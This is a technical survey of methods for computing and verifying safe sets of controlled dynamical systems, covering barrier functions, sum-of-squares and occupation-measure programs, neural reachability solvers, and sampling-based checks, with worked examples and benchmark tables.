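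The gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary of the set h ≥ 0. Without this requirement, h = −x² would pass the test for the system x' = 1. The set is then the single point 0, where the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, but the trajectory starting there leaves immediately.

Some earlier definitions required h never to decrease. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call this stronger than necessary because it stops the system from moving closer to the edge. With the term −α(h), the condition rules out hardly any sets. If a closed, bounded set is defined by h ≥ 0, the gradient of h is nonzero on the set's edge, and some controller keeps the system in the set, then h is a control barrier function on that set.

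A valid h also provides a controller. When the control u enters the dynamics linearly, the inequality is linear in u, so solving a small optimisation problem gives the allowed control closest to what the driver wants. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin to the inequality to cover the time between a digital controller's samples.

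### Why bounded controls make h hard to find

For the cart's right-hand wall, the obvious guess is h = 1 − x. Its rate of change is −v, which no control can affect at that instant. Ames and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which for the cart amounts to lowering the permitted speed in proportion to the distance from the wall:

h = 1 − x − v/c.

The rate of change is now −v − u/c, so on the edge the cart needs u ≤ −cv. If braking were unlimited, any c would work, and a large c would remove only a thin strip of K. With |u| ≤ 1 and speeds up to 1, c can be at most 1. For c = 1, the edge, its mirror image and the limits of K enclose a set of area 3, or 82% of the kernel. The hexagon for c = 2 covers 95% of the kernel, but at top speed on its edge the cart would need twice the available braking.

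The same happens in other systems whose control enters linearly. An unlimited control can raise the rate of change of h as much as necessary wherever it has any effect on h, so only the points where it has no effect need checking. With a bounded control, the whole set needs checking because the control may be too weak at any point. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, say the main difficulty is constructing a large enough controlled invariant set. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) intersects the original set with further sets until the controls can keep the system in what remains. No general construction exists for nonlinear systems, according to Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*.

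One option is to fix a controller and let h(s) be the worst margin along the trajectory it produces from s. This replaces the value function's maximum over controls with a single controller, so h never exceeds the true value. For a cart that brakes to a stop and rests there, the two are equal throughout the kernel. Ames and colleagues point out that without a formula for h, the program has to simulate a trajectory and estimate the gradient numerically, which takes more computation as the number of state variables grows.

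### Proving an inequality with sums of squares

The barrier condition has to hold at infinitely many states. If h, the dynamics and the controller are polynomials, algebra can prove it for all of them at once. A polynomial is a *sum of squares* if it equals q₁² + q₂² + … for some polynomials qᵢ, and it can then never be negative. For the unit disc, the identity

2(1 − x) = (1 − x)² + v² + h

proves that x ≤ 1 wherever h ≥ 0, because every term on the right is then nonnegative.

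To prove that a polynomial p is nonnegative wherever h ≥ 0, a program searches for sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ such that p = σ₀ + σ₁h. For the barrier condition with a controller k(s), p is ∇h · f(s, k(s)) + ah.

Let z be the vector of all monomials (1, x, v, x², xv and so on) up to half the degree of σ₀. Then σ₀ is a sum of squares exactly when σ₀ = zᵀQz for some symmetric matrix Q without negative eigenvalues. The same holds for σ₁, with its own monomials and matrix. Matching the coefficients on both sides of the identity gives linear equations for the entries of both matrices. Finding matrices without negative eigenvalues that satisfy these equations is a *semidefinite program*, which is a convex problem.

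If the search fails, the inequality may still be true. A theorem by Putinar guarantees an identity of this kind for every polynomial that is strictly positive on the set, if the set is bounded and meets a technical condition. But the theorem gives no bound on the degrees of σ₀ and σ₁.

Robots rotate, so their dynamics usually contain sines and cosines. Chaubey and colleagues replace cos θ and sin θ with two new variables whose squares sum to 1, which makes the dynamics polynomial without any approximation. The alternative, fitting polynomials piece by piece and bounding the error, adds no state variables, but the proof must cover every piece and every possible error. In their tests on a vehicle in a coordinated turn and a drone in a vertical plane, the exact version certified larger regions and took less computation than the finest piecewise version.

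### Searching for h and the controller together

When h is fixed, the condition is linear in the controller's coefficients. When h and the controller are both unknown, the condition contains products of their coefficients, so the problem is no longer convex.

An example with two unknowns, q and k, shows this for the cart. Let h = 1 − x² − qv² and u = −kx, with q at least 1 and k at most 1. Then h changes at the rate 2(qk − 1)xv. Since xv takes both signs, the set is invariant only if qk = 1. The pairs q = 1, k = 1 and q = 4, k = 1/4 both meet this condition, but their average, q = 2.5 and k = 0.625, fails because it gives qk ≈ 1.56.

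Most methods alternate between fixing h to solve for the controller and the multipliers, such as σ₁, and fixing those to solve for a better h. Each step is a convex problem or a short series of them. Chun and colleagues start from a small set known to be safe and look for a larger set from which a controller can reach it. Each new set must contain the previous one.

Alternation can still stop far from the best answer. In the family above, a search that starts at q = 4, k = 1/4 cannot move, because fixing either number determines the other, so it returns an ellipse with half the area of the disc. Larger families of polynomials give the search more freedom, but Chun and colleagues note that their iteration in general reaches only a local optimum.

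### Outer approximations from occupation measures

Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013), in *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems*, approach the kernel from outside, which avoids the products. They look for a polynomial p that satisfies

∇p · f(s, u) ≤ βp(s) for every state in K and every allowed control,

where β > 0 is a chosen constant. If p is negative at the start, it falls at least exponentially for as long as the system stays in K. But p is bounded on K, so the system must leave. Every state with p < 0 is therefore unsafe, and the set p ≥ 0 is an outer approximation of the kernel. Because the inequality covers all controls, no controller has to be found and the unknown p appears only linearly.

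For the cart, p = 1.25 − x − v/2 works with β = 2, because

2p − ∇p · f = 2(1 − x) + (1 + u)/2,

and both terms on the right are nonnegative within the limits. At x = 0.85 and v = 1, p is −0.1. It cannot go below −0.25 in K, so the cart leaves K within 0.46 units of time, whatever the driver does. (Under full braking it hits the wall after 0.16.) This polynomial of degree one detects three-eighths of the unsafe area in that corner of the square.

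To find the best p of a given degree, the program adds a second polynomial w with w ≥ 0 and w ≥ p + 1 on K, and minimises the integral of w over K. Since w ≥ 1 wherever p ≥ 0, the integral is at least the volume of the outer approximation.

The method gets its name from the dual form of this problem. Spread starting states over K with density at most 1, and let each follow a trajectory that stays in K forever. The *occupation measure* μ records how much time these trajectories spend in each region of states and controls, with time t weighted by e^(−βt). If μ₀ is the distribution of starting states, then every smooth function p satisfies

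β∫p dμ = ∫p dμ₀ + ∫∇p · f dμ.

This equation is linear in μ and μ₀ even when the dynamics are nonlinear. Korda and colleagues treat the two measures as the unknowns and maximise the total mass of μ₀. The maximum is the volume of the kernel, since trajectories from anywhere else cannot stay in K.

The equation must hold for infinitely many functions p. Requiring it only for polynomials up to degree d, and approximating the conditions on the measures in a similar way, gives one semidefinite program for each d, and these programs form a *hierarchy*. Unlike an alternating search, they need no initial guess. One example in that work is the braking cart with the same limits, and the outer set is already fairly tight at degree 8.

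### What convergence in volume leaves open

Korda and colleagues prove that the volume of the false-safe region goes to zero as the degree rises, but the remaining false-safe states can still lie far from the kernel. A higher degree can also bring back states that a lower one had excluded, since only the optimal values of the programs are certain to improve. Intersecting the sets from all the degrees tried prevents this. Like other outer approximations, these sets do not provide a safe controller.

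The theorem gives no convergence rate. For related hierarchies in optimal control, *Convergence rates of moment-sum-of-squares hierarchies for optimal control problems* (2016) proves an error bound of order 1/log log d at degree d. If the constant were 1, this bound would fall to 0.5 at about degree 1,600 and to 0.25 at about degree 5 × 10²³. The bound is too loose to help choose a degree, though the cart example suggests that real errors can shrink much faster.

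### Inner approximations in the same framework

For a system without control, a program can compute an outer bound on the set of states that leave K, and the remaining states in K are safe. *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems* (Korda, Henrion and Jones, 2012) applies the framework this way to states that reach a target within a finite time.

Oustry, Tacchi and Henrion (2019), in *Inner approximations of the maximal positively invariant set for polynomial dynamical systems*, extended it to an infinite horizon. They require that p never increases along a trajectory in K and that p ≥ 0 on the boundary of K. A trajectory that starts in K with p < 0 can then never reach the boundary, so the set of these starting points is an inner approximation at every degree.

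The proof of convergence in volume assumes that the trajectories that leave K have a finite average exit time. On the interval from −1 to 1, the system x' = x meets this condition, with an average exit time of 1, but x' = x³ does not, because its trajectories move so slowly near 0 that the average is infinite. The proof also assumes that trajectories point strictly inward wherever the safe set touches the boundary of K.

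Control makes the inner problem harder because proving a state safe means finding a control that works, which brings back the product of two unknowns. Proving a state unsafe means ruling out all controls, which gives one linear inequality for each control. The usual solution is to fix a controller first. *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2013) computes inner approximations of the set of states that a given controller brings to a target. If the target is controlled invariant, its union with the computed set is too, but a poor controller gives a small set.

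Limited numerical precision can invalidate these certificates. Oustry and colleagues tested their method on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables, and obtained good results with polynomials of degree 12 and 14. At low degrees, the solver returned a polynomial with coefficients of about 10⁻⁵ that violated several constraints. At higher degrees, the coefficients reached 10⁵ or more and the plotted sets made little sense. Solvers satisfy the equations only up to rounding error, so a rigorous proof needs a separate check that the inequalities hold.

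### How large the programs become

For a polynomial of degree d in N variables, the matrix Q has one row for each monomial of degree at most d/2. The number of rows is the number of ways to choose d/2 items from N + d/2. The table gives the sizes for d = 8. In the method of Korda and colleagues, N counts controls as well as state variables.

| Variables | Rows of Q | Unknown entries of Q | Coefficients to match |
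|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 2,485 | 495 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 43,758 |
| 20 | 10,626 | 56 million | 3.1 million |

At a fixed degree, the number of rows grows polynomially, roughly as N⁴/24 for degree 8. This is consistent with the exponential lower bounds because degree-8 polynomials can describe only a limited range of shapes. More complicated kernels need a higher degree, and with ten variables, raising the degree from 8 to 16 increases the number of rows from 1,001 to 43,758.

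Korda and colleagues' largest example is a double pendulum on a cart, with six state variables and two controls. At degree 4, the computation took 110 seconds with one solver and 10 seconds with another. At degree 6, the faster solver took 420 seconds, and the result was too inaccurate to report. They replaced the pendulum's dynamics with a third-order Taylor expansion without bounding the error, so the degree-4 set is a proven outer approximation only for the simplified model. They say that problems with more than about six states and controls in total require either a low degree or better solvers than the standard free ones.

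Sparsity, meaning that each variable interacts with only a few others, can make the matrices much smaller. Ten braking carts on separate rails have 20 state variables and 10 controls, so at degree 8 a single program for all of them needs a matrix with 46,376 rows. With a separate program for each cart, each matrix has only 35 rows. When the parts of a system interact, a program can restrict p to a sum of polynomials that each involve a few neighbouring variables. Any certificate it finds is valid, but the restriction may exclude the accurate ones. Oustry and colleagues, who were aiming at models of large power grids, named a sparse version of their inner approximation as the next step in 2019.

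## Neural networks that approximate the value function

A neural network can approximate the value function of almost any system, with or without an adversary, whereas a sum-of-squares program requires polynomial dynamics. However, training enforces the Hamilton–Jacobi equation only approximately, and only at sampled states.

### Training on the equation

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, stores the value function in a network that takes a state and a time and returns one number. The network has three layers of 512 units and fewer than a million weights, so it needs less memory than a three-dimensional grid with 100 points per axis.

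The true values for a large system are unknown, so the training program checks the network against the variational inequality. At a random state and time, it computes the network's value and derivatives and substitutes them into the inequality. The result is the residual, which is zero for the true value function wherever that function is smooth. Each iteration draws about 65,000 random states and adjusts the weights to make the residuals smaller.

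A network can have small residuals and still approximate the wrong function. For the braking cart, V = 0 everywhere in K satisfies the variational inequality, because its derivatives are zero and the margin l is never negative in K. Only the condition V = l at the final time T rules this function out. Bansal and Tomlin therefore train the network to match l at time T for 10,000 iterations. Over the next 100,000 iterations, they gradually extend the range of sampled times backward from T, so that correct values spread backward as they do in a grid solver.

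The network's gradient has to be accurate because the Hamiltonian, and therefore the residual, depends on ∇V, and because the controller uses ∇V to choose u. Many networks use the ReLU function, which is zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece. Near the cart's curved edge, ∂V/∂v = −v changes steadily with v, which a ReLU network can only approximate in steps. DeepReach uses sine functions, whose derivatives are also smooth waves. On Air3D, the two-aircraft pursuit game, versions with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid functions had mean squared errors about ten times larger than the sine version.

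On the Air3D problem with a collision radius of 25 cm and a horizon of one second, DeepReach's typical error on the tube's true boundary was 1.4 cm, and it misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Training took 16 hours on one graphics processor, while Weekly and Bayen's grid solver took about a tenth of a second on a similar problem. A network is therefore mainly useful for systems too large for a grid.

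### What the claim about complexity covers

Bansal and Tomlin also solved the same game with six state variables, the position and heading of each aircraft. A grid would need a million times as many points as before, but training took only 17 hours and the error stayed about the same. They conclude that the computation required depends on the complexity of the value function rather than the number of variables.

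The two versions have the same value function in different coordinates, so the test shows that redundant variables add little computation. It does not show what happens when a value function really depends on six variables.

Their nine-dimensional example, in which a pursuer chases two evaders, has similar redundancy. Moving or turning all three vehicles together changes nothing, so the value depends on six relative coordinates. The usual shortcut computes an unsafe set for each pair of vehicles and combines the sets, but it misses states where an evader can dodge the pursuer only by hitting the other evader. After 20 hours of training, the network found such states. In a simulation started from one of them, the pursuer forced the evaders to collide. When the simulation started just outside the region of such states, the evaders narrowly escaped.

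The ten-dimensional example has no such symmetry, because the road is fixed. Two cars, each with five state variables, approach a stranded vehicle from opposite sides and have to pass each other beside it. After 25 hours of training, the controller made one car swerve toward the kerb while the other took a tighter path around the stranded vehicle.

Neither example has a known solution, and the evidence consists of a few simulated trajectories. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect DeepReach to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. They suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a hidden low-dimensional structure.

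### Repairs to the training

The original method has to balance the error at time T against the residual. Singh, Feng and Bansal removed this problem by writing the value function as

V = l(s) + τN(s, τ),

where N is the network's output and τ = T − t is the time to go. At τ = 0 this equals l whatever the weights are, so the final condition always holds.

In high dimensions, the residual alone can be too weak a training signal, so Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) added labels from model-predictive control, which simulates many control sequences and keeps a good one. They label each starting state with the worst margin along the resulting trajectory. Without an adversary, an accurately simulated label can never exceed the true value, because the best control does at least as well as the simulated one.

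MADR, a 2025 extension by Teoh and colleagues, adds an adversary that chooses its actions in these simulations from the current network's gradient. The labels can then be too high if the adversary plays badly, or too low if the controller does. MADR also adds a penalty when the network predicts that a state is safe but the simulated trajectory from it fails.

Other work changes which states are sampled for training. Few uniformly random states lie near the edge of the safe set, where errors matter most. According to *Contract2Reach*, Dallas and colleagues (2026) and Park and Tu (2026) instead sample along trajectories, which concentrates training on states the system visits.

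### Pushing the error to the safe side

These methods still penalise positive and negative residuals equally, although only one sign tends to create false-safe states. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, change the loss to favour the safe sign. Their residual is

r = ∂V/∂τ − H(s, ∇V).

If the horizon grows by a small amount dτ, the best control can change the value by at most H dτ. When r is positive, the network's value changes more favourably than any control allows, so the network tends to overstate the margin. It tends to understate the margin when r is negative.

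The true value function satisfies r ≤ 0 and V ≤ l everywhere, and at each point at least one of the two is an equality. A *subsolution* only has to satisfy the inequalities. By the comparison principle, a subsolution never exceeds the true value. The states where it is positive therefore form an inner approximation of the finite-horizon safe set.

ConDR builds V ≤ l into the network by writing

V = l(s) − τ log(1 + e^N).

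The logarithm is always positive, so V can never exceed l. No similar formula guarantees r ≤ 0, so training aims for r ≤ −ε, where ε is a small positive margin. An error smaller than ε then still leaves r negative. The loss averages three terms over the sampled points:

- The one-sided term, max(0, r + ε), penalises residuals above −ε.
- The tightness term, min(|r + ε|, l − V), is zero when at least one of the two conditions holds with equality.
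- The optimisation term, max(0, −(r + ε)), penalises residuals below −ε and has a much smaller weight.

The one-sided term alone does not rule out useless solutions. For the cart, V = l − 10τ gives r ≤ −9, so this term is zero, but at τ = 1 the function classifies every state as unsafe. The tightness term penalises this function heavily.

### The theorem and its limits

Let V_ε be the exact solution when r + ε replaces r in the equation. Givens and colleagues prove that

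V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V.

V_ε is the value of a slightly harsher problem, which subtracts εt from the margin at time t after the start. Over a horizon τ, this lowers the worst margin by at most ετ and never raises it, so V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V. The proof uses the comparison principle. V_ε satisfies the inequalities for the original problem, which gives V_ε ≤ V, and V − ετ satisfies those for the harsher problem, which gives V − ετ ≤ V_ε.

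For the cart with ε = 0.02 and τ = 1, the last position that V_ε accepts at v = 1 is 0.48 instead of 0.5. The loss grows with the horizon. The cart's margin never exceeds 1, so by τ = 50 the reduction cancels it entirely and V_ε is positive nowhere. Approximating a viability kernel over longer horizons would therefore require smaller values of ε. All the experiments use a horizon of 1.

The theorem covers V_ε but not the trained network, which would be a subsolution only if r were at most zero at every state and time. Training checks only finitely many points, and in a separate random sample, 1% to 3% of points still violated the inequalities.

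The final loss also does not measure how close the network is to V_ε, because V_ε itself has a positive loss. For example, at x = 0.8 and v = −0.5, the cart is moving away from the wall, so V_ε = l = 0.2 and r = −0.5. This value is correct, but the optimisation term still penalises the residual by 0.48 before weighting.

The margin also gives some protection against an inaccurate model. If r ≤ −ε everywhere for the modelled dynamics and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε, then r ≤ 0 for the true dynamics. For the cart, 2% weaker brakes change the Hamiltonian by at most 0.02 when |∂V/∂v| ≤ 1, so ε = 0.02 is a large enough margin. Givens and colleagues tested this on two-aircraft games by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction. The collision rate stayed roughly constant until that fraction reached about ε, and then rose.

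### False-safe states and collisions

The next table compares the methods on Air3D and Air6D, the same game with six variables. The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe states that the network labels safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe states that it labels unsafe. DeepReach here includes the exact final condition.

| Test | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR | ConDR with MADR's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
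| False-safe rate, Air3D | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% | 1.72% |
| False-safe rate, Air6D | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% | 0.23% |
| False-alarm rate, Air3D | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.71% | 0.20% |
| False-alarm rate, Air6D | 0.32% | 0.40% | 0.65% | 0.52% |

ConDR has the fewest false-safe states and the most false alarms, as its loss is designed to produce. But the result varies between training runs. On Air3D, four of the five runs had no false-safe states, so the average of 0.09% implies a rate of about 0.45% in the fifth, twice DeepReach's average. The reference solution comes from a level-set solver with 81 points per axis, and its own error can have either sign. The true tube contains about 46,000 of the solver's grid points, so 0.09% is only about 41 points.

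Givens and colleagues also used each network as a *safety filter*. An ordinary controller flies straight until V falls to zero or below, then the filter takes over and applies the control computed from the gradient of V. In the first two rows of the table below, the starting states are known to be safe and the adversary follows a separately trained DeepReach network. In the other rows, failure may be unavoidable from some starting states. There is no adversary in the nine-dimensional system, which has three cooperating vehicles, or in the thirteen-dimensional one, a drone that must avoid a cylinder.

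| Collision rate | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, safe starts | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Air6D, safe starts | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Air3D, unverified starts | 26.5% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 4.7% |
| Air6D, unverified starts | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Drone, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

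ConDR's filter had the lowest collision rate in every row. It took over about as often as DeepReach's, except on the drone, where it acted in 1.4% of steps and DeepReach's in 0.6%. MADR's extra labels did not help in the two-aircraft games, where its filter had a higher collision rate than DeepReach's.

The second row shows that accurate labels do not guarantee a safe controller. ConDR mislabelled only 0.06% of the unsafe states in Air6D, yet 7.8% of runs using its filter ended in collision, even though they started in states from which a perfect controller would always escape. The filter intervenes only when V reaches zero, which leaves no margin for a late reaction, and it then relies on the gradient of V being correct.

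Givens and colleagues also tested versions of the method on Air3D with parts added or removed. The last column gives collision rates from safe starting states against an adversary that always turns toward the evader. Without a filter, that rate is 17.8%.

| Version | False-safe rate | False-alarm rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.6% |
| DeepReach with V ≤ l built in | 0.14% | 0.35% | 1.9% |
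| V ≤ l and one-sided term, ε = 0 | 0% | 100% | 34.8% |
| Same, plus tightness term | 0.02% | 0.83% | 2.2% |
| Same, plus optimisation term | 0.21% | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| Full ConDR, ε = 0.02 | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.0% |
| Full ConDR without V ≤ l built in | 1.07% | 0.68% | 9.0% |
| Full ConDR without tightness term | 0.06% | 3.92% | 0.0% |

Building in the constraint V ≤ l reduces both kinds of error and more than halves the collisions, even without changing the loss. Removing the constraint from the full method leads to more collisions than with DeepReach's filter. The version that labels every state unsafe has no false-safe states, but it leads to about twice as many collisions as flying with no filter, because its filter is always in control and chooses controls using an unreliable gradient.

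A simpler way to be cautious is to keep DeepReach's network and require V to exceed a positive threshold. To bring the false-safe rate down to 1% on Air3D, DeepReach had to label 9.00% of the state space unsafe and ConDR 8.82%, while the true share is 8.63%. On Air6D the figures were 7.60% and 7.63%, so ConDR had no advantage by this measure. Its advantage was clearer when the filters ran on Air3D, where the other methods avoided all collisions only with thresholds that made them intervene 60% to 80% more often than ConDR.

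### Learning by dynamic programming

Training on the residual requires differentiating the network with respect to the state, and then differentiating the result with respect to the weights. Reinforcement learning avoids this by comparing the values of successive states. If s⁺ is the state one step after s under control u, the value function for an infinite horizon satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over u of V(s⁺) }.

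This equation has many solutions, since any constant below the lowest value of l also satisfies it. Fisac and colleagues (2019) added a discount factor γ < 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over u of V(s⁺) }.

Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Such an operation is called a *contraction*. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess.

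Discounting makes the values too optimistic. The discounted value averages the worst margin so far over all future steps, so early margins count even if the system fails later. Consider the cart at x = 0.7 and v = 0.8, with time steps of 0.1. Even under full braking, it overshoots the wall by 0.02, so the state is unsafe. With γ = 0.99, its discounted value is about −0.011, which is correctly negative. With γ = 0.95, the value is about 0.021, so the state is false-safe. But a factor closer to 1 slows convergence. Reducing an initial error a hundredfold takes up to 90 passes with γ = 0.95 and about 460 with γ = 0.99.

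Training becomes less stable with an adversary. ISAACS (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains networks for the controller, the adversary and the value function together. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty with this approach as a moving target, because the controller and the adversary adapt to each other while both depend on a value function that is also changing.

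### A contraction without a discount

*Contract2Reach* obtains a contraction by cutting the horizon into slices and working backward from the final time. Suppose the program already knows the values one slice later, at time t + Δ. It replaces the time derivative in the equation with a difference between the two slices, and the Hamiltonian with a difference between s and the state that a short step δ leads to. Solving for V(s, t) gives

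V(s, t) = min{ l(s), (1 − β) V(s, t + Δ) + β max over u of V(s + δf(s, u), t) },

with β = Δ/(Δ + δ).

The unknown values on the right-hand side have weight only β, so each pass multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most β. The experiments use Δ = 0.02 and δ = 0.005, which gives β = 0.8. At that rate, reducing the initial error a hundredfold takes about 21 passes. A wrong constant no longer solves the equation, because the known later slice determines the solution.

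As Δ and δ go to zero, the exact solutions of this scheme converge to the true value function. The convergence proof does not cover the neural network or the way the program chooses its training points. Another bound covers approximate updates, but it requires the fitting error to be small at every state. With β = 0.8, a fitting error of 0.001 could grow to 0.04 within one slice, even if the program always found the best control for its current values. The next slice to be trained starts from those values.

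The program trains separate weights for each slice and then freezes them. To produce a training target, it simulates the system from a state, choosing each control from the gradient of the current value functions. It computes one estimate from the contraction formula and another from the worst margin along the trajectory and the frozen value at the trajectory's end. On the larger systems, it uses the lower estimate as the target. About 42% of the starting states lie on the estimated edge of the safe set, which the program finds by repeatedly halving segments that join a state with a positive value to one with a negative value.

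### Choosing controls without gradients

Feng and colleagues use no spatial gradients. When the control enters the dynamics linearly, the best control in continuous time puts each component at one of its limits. To find which limit, their program sets one component at a time to its highest and lowest values, simulates one step for each, and compares the network's values at the two resulting states.

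For the cart at x = 0.6 and v = 0.8, a step of 0.1 with full braking leads to a state with value 0.08, while full acceleration leads to −0.09, so the program chooses braking. With 79 controls, it makes 158 evaluations, whereas trying every combination of their limits would take about 6 × 10²³. A second network learns to imitate these choices. An adversary's actions come from the same kind of test with the signs reversed.

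In discrete time, the best control may lie between its limits. Without an adversary, excluding such controls can only lower the exact value, so this error is conservative. Feng and colleagues give the example of a system moving along a narrow ridge, where any extreme control leads to a fall. They prove that the error disappears as the time step goes to zero, but training does not always improve with smaller steps. On the narrow-passage problem with two cars, the controller succeeded from 99.7% of starts with steps of 0.05 seconds and from 82% with steps of 0.025 seconds. With shorter steps, errors pass through more stages of training.

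This passage problem has ten state variables, as in DeepReach's example, and a horizon of eight seconds. The starting states are ordinary traffic situations from which both cars can reach their goals safely. DeepReach with model-predictive labels succeeded from 2.5% of these states, and a reinforcement-learning method from 3.5%. Feng and colleagues divide the horizon into windows, each with its own networks. With a single network for the whole horizon, their success rate fell to 9.3%.

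### Results in 13 dimensions

*Contract2Reach* and the gradient-free method were both tested on drones with 13 state variables, but on very different tasks. In the *Contract2Reach* test, the drone must avoid a cylinder for one second. The overlap (intersection divided by union) between the states labelled safe and the states the method's own controller kept safe was 99.3%, compared with 99.8% for DeepReach with model-predictive labels. Of the states labelled safe, 0.24% led to failure with *Contract2Reach* and 0.14% with DeepReach. The overlap only measures how well each network agrees with its own controller, so a poor controller that fails exactly where its network predicts would also get a high score.

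In the second task, the drone must fly through a gate one metre wide while staying within limits on its velocity and rotation. No controller can keep it safe from most random starts, largely because of gravity, and no reference solution exists. Feng and colleagues' controller kept the drone safe in 4.8% of random starts, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach with model-predictive labels and none for ISAACS. Their method wrongly labelled as safe 0.14% of the states from which its controller failed, but labelled as unsafe 20% of those from which it succeeded.

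The same method can therefore work nearly perfectly on one 13-dimensional problem and fail almost completely on another. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the gate's sharp edges, near which the sine network produced ripples.

### Are 80 dimensions really 80 dimensions?

The largest benchmark is the publisher–subscriber system. One variable, the publisher x₀, influences all the others, the subscribers x₁, x₂ and so on:

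x₀' = −0.5x₀, xᵢ' = −x₀ − 0.5xᵢ + 0.4uᵢ − 20x₀²xᵢ.

All variables start between −1 and 1, and each control uᵢ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. There is no adversary. The task is to reach a target within one unit of time. The target is the set of states where x₀² plus the average of the xᵢ² is below 1/16.

The true answer is known because the system can be solved one variable at a time. No control affects the publisher, so x₀ at time t is its starting value times e^(−t/2). Given x₀, each subscriber follows a linear equation in one variable with its own control. At any given time, the control can place the subscriber anywhere in a known interval, and the best choice is the point closest to zero. *Contract2Reach* adds up these best choices and searches over the arrival time, which reduces the 80-dimensional problem to 79 one-variable calculations and a one-dimensional search.

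Feng and colleagues compare three methods against this true solution. "Wrongly accepted" is the share of states outside the true set that a method places inside it, and "wrongly rejected" is the share of states inside the true set that a method places outside it.

| Method | Wrongly accepted, 40 variables | Wrongly accepted, 80 variables | Wrongly rejected, 40 variables | Wrongly rejected, 80 variables |
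|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach with model-predictive labels | 2.65% | 2.12% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
| ISAACS | 23.3% | 25.6% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Gradient-free method | 2.32% | 2.10% | 0.03% | 0.005% |

ISAACS did no better than chance. With 40 variables, it accepted about 24% of the states inside the true set and 23% of those outside it. The other two methods were about as accurate with 80 variables as with 40.

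However, the benchmark is much easier than its size suggests. The publisher's state x₀ shrinks only to 0.61 of its starting value in one unit of time, so if it starts further than about 0.41 from zero, it can't reach the target whatever the subscribers do. This excludes 59% of the states. For the rest, only the average over the subscribers matters, and that average is nearly the same for most random states because it combines 39 independent numbers. By the formulas for the true solution, the rule "accept the state if x₀ is between −0.4 and 0.4" is right for about 99% of uniformly random states with 40 variables. It is right even more often with 80 variables, because the average varies less. An error of 2% on random states is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned how the answer depends on the subscribers.

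*Contract2Reach* tests this dependence more directly on two-dimensional slices, where the publisher varies along one axis and several subscribers vary together along the other. The remaining subscribers stay fixed. Random sampling almost never produces such states. The next table gives each method's results with 40 variables at its best learning rate. Steer2Reach is Park and Tu's method.

| Method | Overlap with the controller's results | Slices with the wrong number of boundary curves |
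|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 92.7% | 58% |
| DeepReach with model-predictive labels | 98.3% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 96.8% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 96.3% | 27% |

The method with the best overlap also has the most slices with the wrong number of curves. On 9% of the slices, it gave every state the same label and so found no boundary.

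## Checking a learned safe set

Training gives no bound on a network's error, so its safe set may contain unsafe states, and a user has to check it afterwards. The user can simulate the system from random states in the set and count the failures. This works in any number of dimensions but can never rule out failures in a small fraction of the states. The user can instead prove that a condition holds at every state, but this takes much more computation as the number of state variables or neurons grows.

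### Simulating random starts

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, test a network's value function V̂ by simulating the controller it implies. Starting from a state s, the controller uses the gradient of V̂ to choose controls, and the simulation records the worst margin J(s) along the trajectory. If J(s) is positive, s is safe over the horizon because the controller avoided failure. Otherwise, the test counts s as a failure, although a better controller might still succeed.

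Suppose the controller fails from more than a fraction ε of the states in a set S. A random state from S then passes with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent states all pass with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This is no more than β if

n ≥ ln(1/β)/ε.

After that many simulations without a failure, we can claim with confidence 1 − β that the controller fails from at most a fraction ε of S. For ε = β = 0.001, this takes about 6,900 simulations. Reducing β to 10⁻¹⁶ multiplies that number by only 5.3.

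The formula includes neither the number of state variables nor the size of the network. Each simulation takes longer for a larger system, but the required number of simulations stays the same.

Lin and Bansal take their bound from *scenario optimisation*, a theory that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. Their version requires n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which is 75,683 simulations for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The direct argument above needs about half as many.

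Learned sets rarely pass on the first attempt, so the program looks for a stricter threshold on V̂. It simulates n random states, finds the failing state with the highest V̂, and keeps only states with a higher V̂. It then repeats this with a new sample from the remaining states until a sample contains no failures, usually after three or four rounds. A bad set could pass by luck in any round, so four rounds raise the risk from β to at most 4β.

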